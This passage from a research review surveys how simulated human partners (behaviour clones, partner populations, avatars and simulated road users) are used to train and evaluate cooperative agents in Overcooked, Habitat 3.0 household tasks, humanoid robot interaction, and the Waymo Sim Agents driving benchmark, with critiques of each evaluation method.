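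The result also depended on which games counted. The researchers excluded 41 games in which participants mostly watched the agent or got in its way, apparently to see where it would break. With those games included, the lead over self-play just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06). Leaving them out makes sense for a study of cooperation, but people who meet a new robot at home may well do the same, and the robot would have to cope.

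The researchers attribute the smaller lead mainly to people adapting. In the Cramped Room, a self-play agent carrying soup always took the same route to the hatch, even with someone standing in the way. People worked this out and moved. The test clone could not learn from experience, so it made self-play agents look worse than they were with people. The clone-trained agent gained less from human adaptation because it had fewer odd habits to work around. It also could not learn to take advantage of a partner who adapts, because its training partner never adapted.

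Training with the clones helped less when they were poor models of people, as in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. The results with clones and with people are not exactly comparable, because Carroll and colleagues improved the agents' training settings after the user study and repeated only the simulated tests.

### Fictitious Co-Play and training without human data

A clone acts less predictably than a self-play agent, so training with one exposes the agent to a wider range of situations. Carroll and colleagues considered whether this variety, more than the clone's likeness to people, had produced their result, but thought it unlikely. Two years later, *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method that relied on variety alone.

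Strouse and colleagues call their method Fictitious Co-Play. They first trained 32 agents by self-play. These agents differed only in the random numbers used to set up their networks, but that can be enough for them to learn different conventions. The researchers saved three versions of each agent: before training, when it had reached half its final score, and at the end. This gave them 96 partners with various habits and levels of skill, without extra training. They then trained a new agent with partners drawn at random from this pool. The partners no longer learned, so the new agent had to adapt to them.

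Including less skilled partners in training greatly improved the results. With a clone of human play that was not used in its training, the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game as a team, compared with 4.7 for an agent that had trained only with the finished versions of the 32 partners. With untrained partners, which act more or less at random, the averages were 8.6 and 1.0. Although the Fictitious Co-Play agent had never trained with a model of a person, it also did better with the human clone than an agent that had trained with another such clone.

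The advantage also held with human partners. Strouse and colleagues recruited 114 participants online, and each played 20 one-minute games with changing partners. Participants earned ten cents per soup and, after every second game, said which of their last two partners they preferred. They delivered significantly more soup with the Fictitious Co-Play agent than with agents trained by self-play, in a group, or with a clone. They also preferred it to each of the others, though the preference over the clone-trained agent was only narrowly significant (p = 0.047).

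The agent's movements help explain its scores. It spent more of the game moving than the other agents did, which suggests people blocked its way less often. It also used both pots almost equally, as people do, while the other agents strongly favoured one. One participant said some partners seemed to know how to move around them, while others stayed stuck until the participant moved aside.

This is good evidence that varied partners can replace human recordings in training, but the clone-trained agent was at a disadvantage. Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games per kitchen and split them between two clones, so their training clone learned from far less play than the one in the 2019 study. Their own method also used some human data, because before the user study they used a clone of human players to choose between versions of the method, including the number of training partners.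 The score with this clone rose from 8.4 soups with four training partners to 10.6 with 32, and changed little with more.

Researchers have since used populations of avatars in a similar way to train household robots. Strouse and colleagues warn that tasks larger than a small kitchen could require an impractical number of partners. They also point out that their partners all pursue the game's official score. An agent trained this way may work poorly with people who have other aims.

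### Players with their own preferences

In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) built a kitchen where this happens. Players can make onion soup or tomato soup for the same reward, but the tomatoes are further away. Every partner produced by Fictitious Co-Play learned to cook onions, so the final agent learned to do the same. When its partner started a tomato soup, the agent added onions, which made the soup worthless.

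Their remedy, Hidden-Utility Self-Play, gives each simulated partner a private reward. This is a weighted sum of events in the game,

*hidden reward* = *w*₁*n*₁ + *w*₂*n*₂ + … + *w*ₘ*n*ₘ,

where *n*₁ might be the number of tomatoes the player puts in a pot and *n*₂ the number of dishes it picks up. A player with a large weight on the first event and zero on the rest will cook tomatoes whether or not that is efficient. The researchers draw the weights at random and train pairs in which one player pursues its hidden reward while the other pursues the game's score. They discard partners that behave too much like others and combine the rest with an equal number of ordinary partners. An agent then trains with all of them, and has to infer from what its partner does what that partner wants.

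Yu and colleagues prove that, for any fixed way of playing, some hidden reward would lead a player to adopt it. The proof allows any reward, but the method searches only weighted sums of events someone listed in advance. The proof also excludes players who change their behaviour as they get to know the agent, as people did in the 2019 study.

The researchers compared their agent with Fictitious Co-Play and two variants of it that encourage differences between the partners. Maximum Entropy Population rewards variety in the partners' choices, and Trajectory Diversity favours partners whose games unfold differently. The table gives average scores.

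| Partner and kitchen | Fictitious Co-Play | Maximum Entropy Population | Trajectory Diversity | Hidden-Utility Self-Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone, Counter Circuit (first position) | 96 | 109 | 60 | 107 |
| Program that only adds tomatoes, onion and tomato kitchen | 16 | 20 | 23 | 278 |
| People, larger kitchen with three recipes | 317 | 321 | 324 | 383 |

Yu and colleagues divided 60 volunteers among five kitchens. In the first stage, participants played however they liked and ranked the agents by helpfulness. In the second, they tried to score as many points as possible. The order matters because people trying to score points may adapt to an agent's habits, and a high score would not show that they had done all the adapting. Participants clearly preferred the hidden-reward agent in the free stage. In the scoring stage, it did about as well as the others in the two easier onion kitchens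 and significantly better in Counter Circuit.

In the kitchen with distant tomatoes, the hidden-reward agent put the wrong ingredient into a partly made tomato soup 0.21 times per game, compared with about 0.4 for the other agents. It was also the only agent that ever added the missing tomatoes. When people wanted onion soup, it still scored 340, close to the 344 of the best other agent.

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) varies how partners cooperate rather than what they want. Its method, CoMeDi, looks for partners that score badly with one another, since each must then have found a different convention. A further training step keeps them from getting low scores through sabotage. In a user study in Overcooked, people averaged 3.25 with an expert human partner, and CoMeDi's agent was the only one to beat that score (p = 0.045). The players did not all follow one convention,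 so part of the agent's strength came from having learned several that people use.

A third approach returns to human recordings but tries to get more variety from them. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) trains a generative model of partners on recorded play. Because human recordings are scarce, one version trains first on a population of simulated players and then on the human games. In the user study, each participant plays several rounds with agents drawn from nine policies in random order, so that the player's growing skill does not systematically favour one method.

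### What clones leave out

A single clone has to represent everybody in the recordings. Yu and colleagues compared the paths of the 2019 clones with those of real players and found that the clones covered only a narrow part of what people did. The clones were also trained on recordings from kitchens that had only onions, so they could not have revealed the problem with tomatoes.

This makes a clone test a weak predictor of which agent will play well with people. In Counter Circuit, Maximum Entropy Population did as well as Hidden-Utility Self-Play with the clone, or slightly better. With people in the same kitchen, Hidden-Utility Self-Play did significantly better. One reason was that it passed onions across the counter more often than the other agents.

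*Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (Knott, Carroll and colleagues, 2021) looked for failures that don't show up in average scores, using small tests in which the right move is obvious. In one, the partner has walked away from the keyboard, so the agent should take over the partner's job. In another, the partner insists on delivering a soup, so the agent has to get out of the way. No agent trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65% on the tests. A hand-written planning program scored 86% on the tests of unusual kitchen situations and 95% on the tests of unusual partners.

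Average scores were also a misleading guide to improving the agents. Starting each training game from a moment in a recorded human game made the agents more robust in these tests, yet their average score with simulated players stayed the same or fell. In another experiment, Knott and colleagues trained one agent with 20 clones and another with 10 clones and 10 planning programs. Training with the mixed group raised the average score considerably but made little difference to the test results. The researchers suggest that the score rose because the simulated players used to evaluate the agents were also half clones and half planning programs.

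That is the clearest sign in this work that an agent can benefit from a test partner that resembles its training partners. Carroll and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning will exploit the errors clones make in unfamiliar situations, and a test clone may share those errors. The large lead with the test clone and the smaller one with people fit this explanation, but human adaptation would produce the same pattern. Training with a clone also does not guarantee success in a clone test, since Fictitious Co-Play won that test in 2021. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to test whether the moves that earn points with a clone also work with people.

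Knott and colleagues did not run a user study. In early trials with people, players differed so much that the researchers would have needed a very large sample to tell which agents were more robust. Their tests are cheaper than a study of that size, but they cover only problems that the test writers thought of.

### New partners in new kitchens

In most of these experiments, the agent meets a new partner in a kitchen it already knows. Gessler, Dizdarevic and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, question how much such experiments measure cooperation. They also trained agents on situations that an unfamiliar partner might create, and found that agents trained separately could then work together. They conclude that agents fail with new partners in the original game largely because the situations are unfamiliar, and less because their conventions clash. Their new version of the game hides some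 information from the players and adds chance events, so experience of many situations is no longer enough.

This would help explain why such different remedies worked. An erratic clone, an untrained partner and a game that starts halfway through all put the agent in situations that self-play would not. It would also mean that a good score in the original game is weaker evidence of an agent's ability to understand people than it seems.

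Varying the kitchen is another way to broaden an agent's experience. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) builds on a 2025 finding that self-play across many generated kitchens can produce agents that cooperate with people. Its method, Cross-Environment Co-Play, adds varied partners by training several self-play agents in generated kitchens and saving early, middle and late versions of each. A final agent then trains with these versions as partners across many kitchens. It also learns to predict the next state of the game, and to do this well it has to anticipate its partner's next move as well as the effects of its own.

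Zhang and colleagues first tried the method in a simple game in which two agents must meet at one of two goals. With a new partner and new goal positions, their agent scored about twice as much as one trained by self-play across many layouts. In Overcooked, they tested their agent in the five original kitchens, none of which it had seen. It scored higher on average than the agents they compared it with, even though most of those had trained in these kitchens. This was true both with independently trained partners and with clones of human players.

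The partners were no more varied than those of Fictitious Co-Play. On a measure of how differently partners act in the same situation, they scored 0.30, compared with 0.31 for Fictitious Co-Play and 0.43 for CoMeDi. The improvement therefore probably came more from the varied kitchens and the prediction task. Removing the prediction task clearly lowered the agent's scores with independently trained partners.

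They also tested the agent with 73 real people, each of whom played either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit with six types of agent in random order. People scored significantly more with the new agent than with any other, and rated it as better at adapting to them, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way. For the other three kitchens, the evidence about human partners comes only from clones, which Zhang and colleagues built from recordings from Carroll's team's 2019 study. Each participant spent only 200 steps with each agent, half as long as in 2019, which left little time for the human adaptation that had narrowed the gap between agents in that study.

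## Habitat 3.0 and human avatars for household robots

A player in Overcooked fills one square of a grid, but a person at home can reach across a table or block a hallway. *Habitat 3.0* (Puig, Undersander and colleagues, 2023) presented a simulator of furnished homes that a robot shares with a human avatar. The robot is a copy of Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot with an arm. The team, at Meta, trained it in 37 homes and tested it in ten others.

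### What an avatar consists of

Each avatar has a skeleton of bones that rotate at the joints, and a surface mesh, or skin, that follows the skeleton. The simulator uses the skeleton to set the avatar's pose and detect collisions. The skin makes the avatar look like a person but has no effect on the physics.

The bodies come from SMPL-X, a model of human shape and posture derived from data on real bodies. It describes a person with 109 numbers for the rotation of the joints in the body, hands and face, and ten for the body's shape. Drawing the ten shape numbers at random produces a new, plausible build. To save computing time, Puig and colleagues generated 12 bodies in advance (four male, four female and four neutral) and stored them. This makes the skin slightly less realistic, because it no longer changes shape with each pose as it would in the full SMPL-X model.

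The avatar's movements are stored too. To walk somewhere, the avatar follows a list of points from a path planner that avoids the furniture. It turns on the spot to face the next point, then repeats one recorded pair of steps until it arrives. For reaching, the team computed a set of poses in advance, each with the feet fixed and one hand at a different point around the body. The simulator draws a straight line from the hand to the object and blends the stored poses closest to each point on the line. When the hand arrives, the object sticks to it. The method fails if the object is too near or too far.

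A planner or a learned policy chooses the next skill, such as walking to the table, picking up a cup or putting it down. These shortcuts make the simulation fast. Running 16 homes at once on one graphics processor, the simulator produces about 1,190 frames a second with an avatar and a robot, compared with 1,345 with two robots. Speed matters because the robot needed 100 million steps of practice to learn to tidy and about 200 million to learn to follow someone.

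The avatars leave out much of what people do around a robot. In these experiments they only walk and reach, and Puig and colleagues note that their method may not suit actions such as sitting down or opening a cabinet. Neither the avatar nor the robot can speak. The model also does not represent hesitation, glances to check what the robot is doing, or changes of mind partway through a task.

### Following a person and tidying together

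In the first task, the robot must find the avatar in an unfamiliar home, then follow it at a distance of one to two metres while facing it. The robot has a depth camera, which measures how far away things are, and a detector that reports whether a person is in view. It also receives the avatar's distance and direction at all times, even through walls. During training, it earns a steady reward for staying within the set distance and more for facing the avatar. A collision ends the episode, so the robot can earn no more reward.

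The trained robot found the avatar in 97% of episodes, while a hand-written controller with a map of the home always found it. The trained robot also learned to back away and to make room in narrow places, but 51% of its episodes still ended in a collision, about the same as the hand-written controller's 52%. The avatar's behavior partly explains this rate, since it took the shortest path between random points whatever the robot did, while most people would slow down or step aside. Still, a robot that collides this often is not ready to follow a person who isn't watching it.

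In the second task, the robot and the avatar have to move two objects to new places in the home. The robot is given the current and target locations of both objects, but not which one the avatar will take. An episode succeeds if both objects are in place before time runs out.

Puig and colleagues also measured relative efficiency, which compares the number of steps the avatar needs alone with the number the pair needs. If the pair finishes in half the steps, relative efficiency is 200%. At 100%, the robot saves no time. (The formula as printed divides by the pair's steps or the episode's step limit, whichever is larger, so it cannot give values above 100%. The reported results fit the definition in words.)

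Habitat 3.0 trained robots with different sets of partners. Some partners learned their behaviour alongside the robot, while others followed a planner that chose which objects they moved. Each robot was then tested with the same ten partners in homes it had not seen. It had met about a third of these partners in training.

| Partners in training | Success with training partners | Success with test partners | Relative efficiency with training partners | Relative efficiency with test partners |
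|---|---|---|---|---|
| One learned partner | 98.5% | 50.9% | 159% | 106% |
| One planned partner, who always moves the same object | 91.2% | 50.4% | 152% | 110% |
| Two planned partners, one for each object | 66.9% | 70.2% | 110% | 102% |
| Three planned partners, including one who moves both objects | 77.8% | 71.8% | 119% | 102% |
| Four planned partners, including one who does nothing | 72.4% | 71.3% | 105% | 104% |
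| Eight learned partners | 92.2% | 48.5% | 135% | 100% |

The robot trained with one learned partner did almost perfectly with that partner because the two had divided the work. The robot always went for one object and left the other. This worked just as well with test partners who took the other object, but when a partner went for the same object as the robot, neither moved the other one. The 50.9% is therefore an average of very good and very bad pairings.

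A robot trained with several planned partners had to watch what its partner did because it could not rely on a fixed division of work. This made it less efficient with any one partner but more dependable across all ten. Puig and colleagues found that the eight learned partners behaved too much alike, even though they had started from different random settings. The robot trained with them did no better with the test partners than one trained with a single partner.

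These results also depend on the robot having a map and being able to pick up any object within reach instantly. The team replaced these perfect skills with learned ones that used only the robot's own sensors, without retraining the policy that chose between them. For the robot trained with three planned partners, success fell to 41% with its training partners and 21% with the test partners.

Another experiment shows why success and efficiency are not enough to judge a household robot. The robot could normally interrupt its work to make small movements, such as backing up to let the avatar pass. When the team removed these movements, success with the test partners rose from 72% to 77%. Relative efficiency rose from 102% to 112% because the robot no longer spent time getting out of the way. But the share of episodes with a collision rose from 17% to 33%.

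### Thirty people at a keyboard

Puig and colleagues then let people control the avatar. Thirty participants used a keyboard and mouse to tidy a simulated home, and none of them met a physical robot. Each completed ten episodes alone, ten with the robot trained alongside one learned partner, and ten with the robot trained alongside three planned partners, in varying order.

Both robots reduced the number of steps participants needed, from an estimated 1,253 alone to 937 with the robot trained with a single partner and 1,015 with the other robot. Those figures correspond to relative efficiencies of 134% and 123%. Both improvements were statistically significant, but the difference between the two robots fell just short of significance (p = 0.053).

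The two robots had ranked in the same order with the ten simulated test partners as they did with people. In both tests, partners were slightly more efficient with the robot trained with one partner, while the robot trained with three did a larger share of the work. Puig and colleagues conclude that tests with avatars can indicate how methods will rank with people. The evidence for this is thin, because two robots would rank in the same order by chance half the time, and the difference in efficiency was small and uncertain in both tests.

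With avatars, the robot trained with three partners had a success rate 21 percentage points higher than the other robot's, but people completed every episode with both. A developer who chose by success with avatars would have rejected the robot that was, if anything, faster with people.

Puig and colleagues attribute the difference to people adapting more than the avatars did, as people also did in Overcooked. Participants worked out which object the robot was going for and changed their own plans, or moved aside to let it pass. Tests with avatars therefore underestimated how often a pair would finish and didn't show how much of the adapting the person would have to do.

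Using a keyboard to control an avatar also limits what the study can show about life with a robot. The two robots collided with the participant's avatar in 12% and 13% of episodes, but participants couldn't feel the collisions. When a real robot with an arm comes up behind someone, that person may stop, back away or refuse to turn round. Participants also saw markers pointing towards the objects they had to move, so they had less searching to do and could give the robot more attention.

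### Carrying and passing things in a real room

In 2026, several teams paired robots trained in simulation with people. Zhang, Li and colleagues trained a Unitree G1 humanoid robot to move loads with a partner (*Physical Contracts for Plug-Compatible Human-Humanoid Collaboration*, 2026). Sharing a load is harder than tidying side by side because each carrier feels the other's mistakes through the load.

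They compared two kinds of simulated partner, neither of which was a human avatar. One was a script that moved the partner's end of the load with small random errors, such as two centimetres of vertical jitter. The other was a second simulated carrier that learned together with the robot, so each had to adjust to the other. In the physical tests, a person replaced the simulated partner, and the robot did no further learning. A motion-capture system measured the person's movements and sent them to the robot in the same format as the simulated partner's.

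Each robot had five trials per task. Both succeeded in all five trials at pushing an object into position. When carrying a load through narrow gates and bends, the robot trained with a script succeeded twice and the robot trained with a learning partner succeeded all five times. With very long objects, the first robot succeeded twice and the second four times. If the robots were equally good, seven successes in ten carrying trials would split five to two in the second robot's favour by chance about one time in twelve, so the carrying results are suggestive at best.

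The simulated results support them. Averaged over nine scenarios, the robot trained with a scripted partner succeeded 56.5% of the time, compared with 82.1% for the robot trained with a learning partner. The two robots also used different learning algorithms, which makes the cause less certain. However, Zhang and colleagues tried three algorithms with learning partners, and all three beat the scripted version in every scenario. This suggests that the partner was the main reason, and that a partner can be useful in training without looking or moving like a human, as long as it responds.

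A simpler model of the partner is enough for a relay. In *MATE*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a virtual-reality system that lets people in different places each control a humanoid in the same simulated room. They recorded people acting out joint tasks and added altered copies of the recordings, for a total of about 24 hours of training data. A robot then learned one of the roles by imitation. In the relay, a partner puts a bottle down at a halfway point, and the robot picks it up and carries it the rest of the way.

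In simulation, the robot succeeded in nine of ten trials with another humanoid that replayed a human operator's recorded movements. In the physical test, a person placed the bottle, varying the position and timing, and the robot succeeded in seven of ten trials without any training on real data. Yu and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to differences in how the robot saw the scene and in how objects were shaped and behaved when touched, rather than to the person.

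This is a good result for transfer, but the robot could mostly ignore its partner and respond to the bottle appearing on a table. Passing the bottle directly requires the two to meet at the right moment. In ten simulated trials of that task, the same robot model received the bottle six times and put it in the right place only twice. Yu and colleagues physically tested only the relay, so the drop from 90% to 70% may understate the drop in tasks that depend on a person's timing.

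### Helping people stand and touching them

A robot that lifts someone has to account for how that person's body moves. In *Learning Robot Policies for Whole-Body Mobility Assistance via Dynamic Human Motion Generation*, Ban, Nagai and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to put its arms under a seated person's armpits and help them stand. They first used reinforcement learning to train the simulated patient to respond to the robot's movements. Earlier simulations of care had mostly used patients who stayed still or barely responded.

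The simulated patient received rewards for standing up and keeping its feet on the floor. To make its movements realistic, the engineers trained a second neural network to distinguish them from motion-capture recordings of people, and the patient received more reward when the network failed. Without this extra reward, patients rose in unnatural postures. Another reward encouraged different ways of standing up, and the engineers also varied the patient's body size and muscle strength.

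They then used a hand-written controller to assist these patients, kept the successful attempts, and trained the robot to imitate those attempts using only its camera images and joint readings. The trained robot succeeded in 95.7% of 300 simulated cases. To check that the patients needed help, Ban and colleagues repeated 60 successful cases but stopped the robot partway through the lift, and none of the patients managed to stand.

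After training only in simulation, the robot did not reliably raise its arms high enough to support a person when tested on a physical manikin. The team therefore trained it further on five recorded demonstrations with a real person, which lasted a little over six minutes in total. The robot then helped one able-bodied participant, who was not in the training data, to stand. Ban and colleagues do not report the number of trials or a success rate.

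That participant is also a weaker test than the simulated patients in one respect, because an able-bodied person can stand up without help. The demonstration shows that the robot can make contact and move with someone, but it provides little evidence about whether the robot would lift a person who depends on it. The simulated patients do need help, but they always cooperate. Ban and colleagues trained them to respond to assistance but did not train them to recover from arbitrary mistakes by the robot. The team also discarded failed interactions before training, so the robot would have no experience with a patient who panics and pulls away.

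*VLM-Guided Contact Retargeting and Generative Partner Modeling for Humanoid-Human Interaction* (Shibata, Amaya and colleagues, 2026) covers briefer contact: high-fives, handshakes, hugs, linked arms and pats on the back. It starts from motion-capture recordings of two people and replaces one of them with a G1 robot. The other becomes the simulated partner and replays the recorded movements.

Physics engines often represent a body as a set of simple capsules, which look nothing like a person to a depth camera. Shibata and colleagues kept the capsules for collisions but covered them with an SMPL-X skin, updated at every step, for the robot's camera to see. Because the partner may fill the camera's view or fall largely outside it during a hug, the team also trained the robot's network to predict the partner's past, present and future posture from the parts it could see. With this training,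 the robot reproduced a larger share of the recorded contacts to within 30 centimetres in four of the five simulated interactions. The share rose from 47% to 68% for linked arms but fell from 15% to 13% for high-fives.

With no training on real data, the physical robot succeeded in 31 of 50 trials with a real partner, ten trials for each of five interactions. Shibata and colleagues used an earlier version of the model for these trials, with a simpler image-processing network, so the physical and simulated results come from slightly different systems. A replayed partner in simulation also raises a hand for a high-five at the recorded moment even if the robot is late, while a real partner can wait, lean in or correct the aim. Such adjustments may have contributed to some of the 31 successes, and measuring how far the partner moved to meet the robot would show how much.

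### People who give signals, help or interfere

In all these tests, the person wanted the robot to succeed and did what the task required. *HRIBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also includes people who interfere. It has 13 simulated tasks for a robot arm, with the person in one of three roles. An instructor uses a gesture or a demonstration to show the robot what to do. A collaborator works with it, for example by handing over an object. An intruder disrupts the task, and the robot has to keep the person safe, adjust and then recover.

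A language model writes a script for each scene, specifying the person's role, the order of events and what counts as success. Another model turns descriptions of the person's actions into movements of a human skeleton. Of 2,000 generated sequences, 786 passed the automatic and manual checks. Others failed because, for example, the person passed through an object or a gesture missed its target.

Liu and colleagues trained three robot models on scenes of the same kind, then tested them on ten new episodes per task. The best success rates were 53% with instructors, 50% with collaborators and 10% with intruders. The robots often carried on with their original plan after the person had disrupted it. All three models scored perfectly in the intruder tasks for doing things in the right order, because a robot can follow the planned order even after the plan has stopped making sense.

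The intruders moved the same way whatever the robot did, which makes the comparison fair but means none could back off when a robot yielded. Liu and colleagues warn that simulated avatars cannot capture all the variety and ambiguity of human behaviour. Their simulator also only approximates physical contact, and they say nobody should treat the benchmark as a test of real-world safety.

They nevertheless found the simulated scenes useful for training. They took one task for each role and recorded 20 demonstrations of each task on a small physical arm. A robot model trained only on these demonstrations succeeded in 3 of 30 physical trials, ten per task. When the model first trained on simulated versions of the same tasks, with generated human movement as the partner, it succeeded in 13. In the intruder task, its successes rose from zero to four out of ten.

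The improvement may not come from the simulated people alone, because the extra training also gave the robot more practice with the arm and the objects. Training another copy on the same simulated tasks without the people would separate their effect from that of the extra practice.

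## Simulated drivers and pedestrians for self-driving cars

A self-driving car may have dozens of drivers, cyclists and pedestrians around it, while a household robot usually deals with one or two people. A mistake at speed can kill someone, so developers do much of their testing in simulation. The robotaxi company Waymo (2026) reports that its cars have driven nearly 200 million miles without a driver on real roads and billions more in virtual worlds. The value of those virtual miles depends partly on how the simulated road users behave.

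### Recordings, rules and learned drivers

The simplest method is to replay what a car's sensors recorded of everyone nearby while a new driving policy controls the car.

Suppose the recorded car drove past a woman waiting at the kerb, and she stepped into the road behind it in the sixth second. In the simulation, the new policy brakes for her and has stopped the car by the fourth second. A real pedestrian would probably see this and cross, but the replayed one stands still until the sixth second because that is when she moved in the recording. If the car pulls away in the fifth second, she walks into its path, and the simulator counts a collision against the policy even though the car had stopped to let her cross.

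Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* that replayed road users seem much more aggressive than real ones because they never leave their recorded route. But replay preserves what people actually did, so *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark that recreates real intersections, still uses it.

Hand-written rules let simulated drivers respond. A standard choice is the Intelligent Driver Model, which computes a car's acceleration from its speed *v* and the gap *s* to the vehicle ahead:

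*acceleration* = *a*[1 − (*v*/*v*₀)⁴ − (*d*/*s*)²].

Here *a* is the car's maximum acceleration and *v*₀ is the speed its driver would choose on an empty road. The gap the driver wants, *d*, grows with speed and with how fast the car is approaching the one in front. On an empty road the last term is close to zero, and the car speeds up until it reaches *v*₀. If the gap is only half what the driver wants, the last term is 4 and the car brakes firmly.

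Such rule-based drivers accommodate only the vehicle ahead of them in their lane, though Montali and colleagues call them overly accommodating. *nuPlan-R* (2025) describes a junction where a rule-based car always forced its way through because it did not treat the self-driving car as something to interact with. A learned driver yielded at the same junction. Replacing the rule-based traffic with learned traffic also lowered the score of a planner that itself follows the Intelligent Driver Model, from 72.4 to 70.8 on one set of scenarios and from 62.3 to 57.5 on another. The choice of traffic therefore affects the result, but the lower scores don't establish which traffic is more realistic.

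Learned models copy human driving from recordings. SMART, the basis of many current models, divides movement into half-second pieces and predicts each road user's next piece from the map and everyone's recent movements, as a language model predicts the next word. *Driving is a Game* (2025), which tests a driving policy against replayed, rule-based and learned traffic, uses a version with 1,024 possible pieces. Because these models are trained by behaviour cloning, small errors can compound, so some teams continue training them on their own rollouts to teach them to recover from mistakes.

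Simulators often model pedestrians and cyclists more crudely than drivers, even though a car can hurt them more easily. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which introduced the nuPlan benchmark, makes only cars reactive, on the grounds that pedestrians and cyclists often behave uncooperatively and are hard to model. *SPACeR* (2025), a method for training simulated drivers by self-play, keeps pedestrians and cyclists on their recorded paths, so they cannot react to the car, and evaluates only vehicles.

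### How the Waymo challenge measures realism

Montali and colleagues at Waymo set up the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge in 2023 to compare models of road users on the same scenes. In each scene, the model receives a map and 1.1 seconds of recorded movement, which is 11 positions for each road user. It must then continue the scene for 8 seconds in 80 steps, moving up to 128 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. It produces 32 possible futures for each scene.

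At every step, the model must account for where everyone has moved. The part that drives the self-driving car must also be separate from the part that moves everyone else, so that developers could in principle swap in a new driving policy.

The recording contains only one real future for each scene, but people in the same situation might have acted differently. Waymo therefore uses the 32 simulated futures to estimate how probable the real one was. Waymo's *Sim Agents* rules list ten features to compare.

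| Group | Features |
|---|---|
| Motion | Speed, acceleration, turning speed, change in turning speed |
| Interaction | Collisions, distance to the nearest road user, time until a collision at current speeds |
| Position on the map | Leaving the road, distance to the road's edge, running a red light |

For a feature such as speed, a program sorts all of a road user's simulated values into bins. The share of values in a bin serves as its probability. The program looks up the bin that contains the real value at each step and combines the probabilities into a likelihood,

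*m* = exp[(1/*T*) Σ log *p*ₜ],

where *p*ₜ is the probability of the real value at step *t* and *T* is the number of steps.

Suppose a real car spends half the 8 seconds at about 5 metres per second and the other half at about 10 (the numbers are invented). If 40% of the simulated speeds fall in the lower bin and 10% in the higher one, *m* is √(0.4 × 0.1), or 0.2. Even a model that copied the recording perfectly 32 times would score only 0.5, because the bins pool values from every moment of the rollout, so each bin would hold half of them. Waymo pools the values so that a simulated driver doesn't lose points for braking a second later than the recorded one.

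For collisions and leaving the road, the likelihood depends only on whether the event happened at any point in each simulated future. If the real driver did not crash but the simulated one crashed in 8 of the 32 futures, the real outcome has a likelihood of about 0.75.

The final score is a weighted average of the ten likelihoods, averaged over all scenes. Daphne Cornelisse, who studies simulated drivers, explains in a critique of the challenge, *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, that collisions and leaving the road each account for 25% of the score, while the four motion features together account for 20%.

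### The latest scores

According to its *Challenges* page, Waymo is not holding a formal contest in 2026 but still accepts entries to the leaderboard. The highest score published under the current rules appears to be 0.7865, which *AutoWorld* (2026) reports for its own model. The model uses raw laser measurements to predict which parts of the space around the car will be occupied over time, then generates road users' movements to match. The table also includes reference scores from *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026).

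| Model | Overall | Motion | Interaction | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps the same speed and direction | 0.3985 | 0.2253 | 0.4327 | 0.4535 |
| SMART | 0.7814 | 0.4854 | 0.8089 | 0.9153 |
| DecompGAIL | 0.7864 | 0.4919 | 0.8152 | 0.9176 |
| AutoWorld | 0.7865 | 0.4931 | 0.8143 | 0.9185 |
| Copy of the real recording | 0.8330 | 0.5565 | 0.8576 | 0.9593 |

AutoWorld's score is about 89% of the way from the crudest model's score to that of a perfect copy. *RLFTSim* (2026) reports a slightly higher score for its own model, 0.7867, but assumes that the model's drivers obey traffic lights perfectly. AutoWorld's comparison lists the same model at 0.7857. RLFTSim also estimates a standard error of about 0.0003 for scores on Waymo's validation scenes. If errors on the test scenes are similar, AutoWorld's lead of 0.0001 over DecompGAIL is too small to show that it is the better model.

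RLFTSim trained a version of SMART directly on the realism score. The model generated several futures for each scene and was rewarded for each one according to how much the group's score would drop without it. This raised the score on the validation scenes from 0.7804 to 0.7830. When the researchers rewarded the model only for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, its score fell to 0.7786. They caution that scores may have levelled off partly because the measure is flawed, not because the simulated traffic is nearly as good as it can get.

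Cornelisse's analysis suggests one such fault, which is that models earn points for copying mistakes in the data. In 5,000 randomly chosen training scenes, 4.2% of the recorded paths contained a collision and 16.3% left the road. She considers the collisions almost certainly labelling errors, since the data come from ordinary driving. She then scored a hypothetical driver that matched the recorded paths exactly, except that it never collided or left the road. It scored 0.72, which would have put it 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard. The same fault may explain why rewarding RLFTSim's drivers for safety lowered their score.

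The measure also distinguishes poorly between bad and very bad driving. Cornelisse took perfect copies of crash-free recordings and added one collision to each of the 32 futures, which lowered the score from 0.82 to 0.57. When she put all the collisions into a single future, the score barely changed.

### Reckless drivers and unfamiliar cars

A high score is weak evidence that a model simulates rare or reckless behaviour well. Montali and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset has few examples of such behaviour. If one scene in a thousand contained a drunk driver and a model scored zero on that scene, its average would drop by less than 0.001.

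Several entrants in 2023 also designed their models to minimize collisions. Montali and colleagues note that distracted drivers and near misses are part of real traffic, so removing collisions makes the simulation less realistic in this respect. It can also make the self-driving car look safer than it is, because discarding every simulated future with a crash also removes the crashes the car caused.

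The rules leave out other dangers. No road user can enter a scene after the simulation starts, so a child cannot run out from behind a parked van. The score also covers only selected road users, so *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) adds a separate check for collisions and traffic violations among all moving road users.

A further weakness is that entrants' models control the self-driving car as well as the traffic, while developers want to know how the simulated people respond to a car they don't control. *Beyond Simulation* (2025) tested leading models by making the car follow the recorded path it had actually taken while the model moved everyone else. Some models that had done well when they controlled the whole scene failed when they no longer controlled the car.

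AutoWorld includes a similar check on nuPlan with two outside driving policies. When AutoWorld controlled all road users, including the self-driving car, the collision rate was 8.1%. When an outside policy drove the car, simulated road users collided with it in 10.5% of cases with one policy and 13.1% with the other, and their time off the road rose from 5.9% to about 13%. Nexus, an earlier model, had collision rates of 34.5% and 38.3%.

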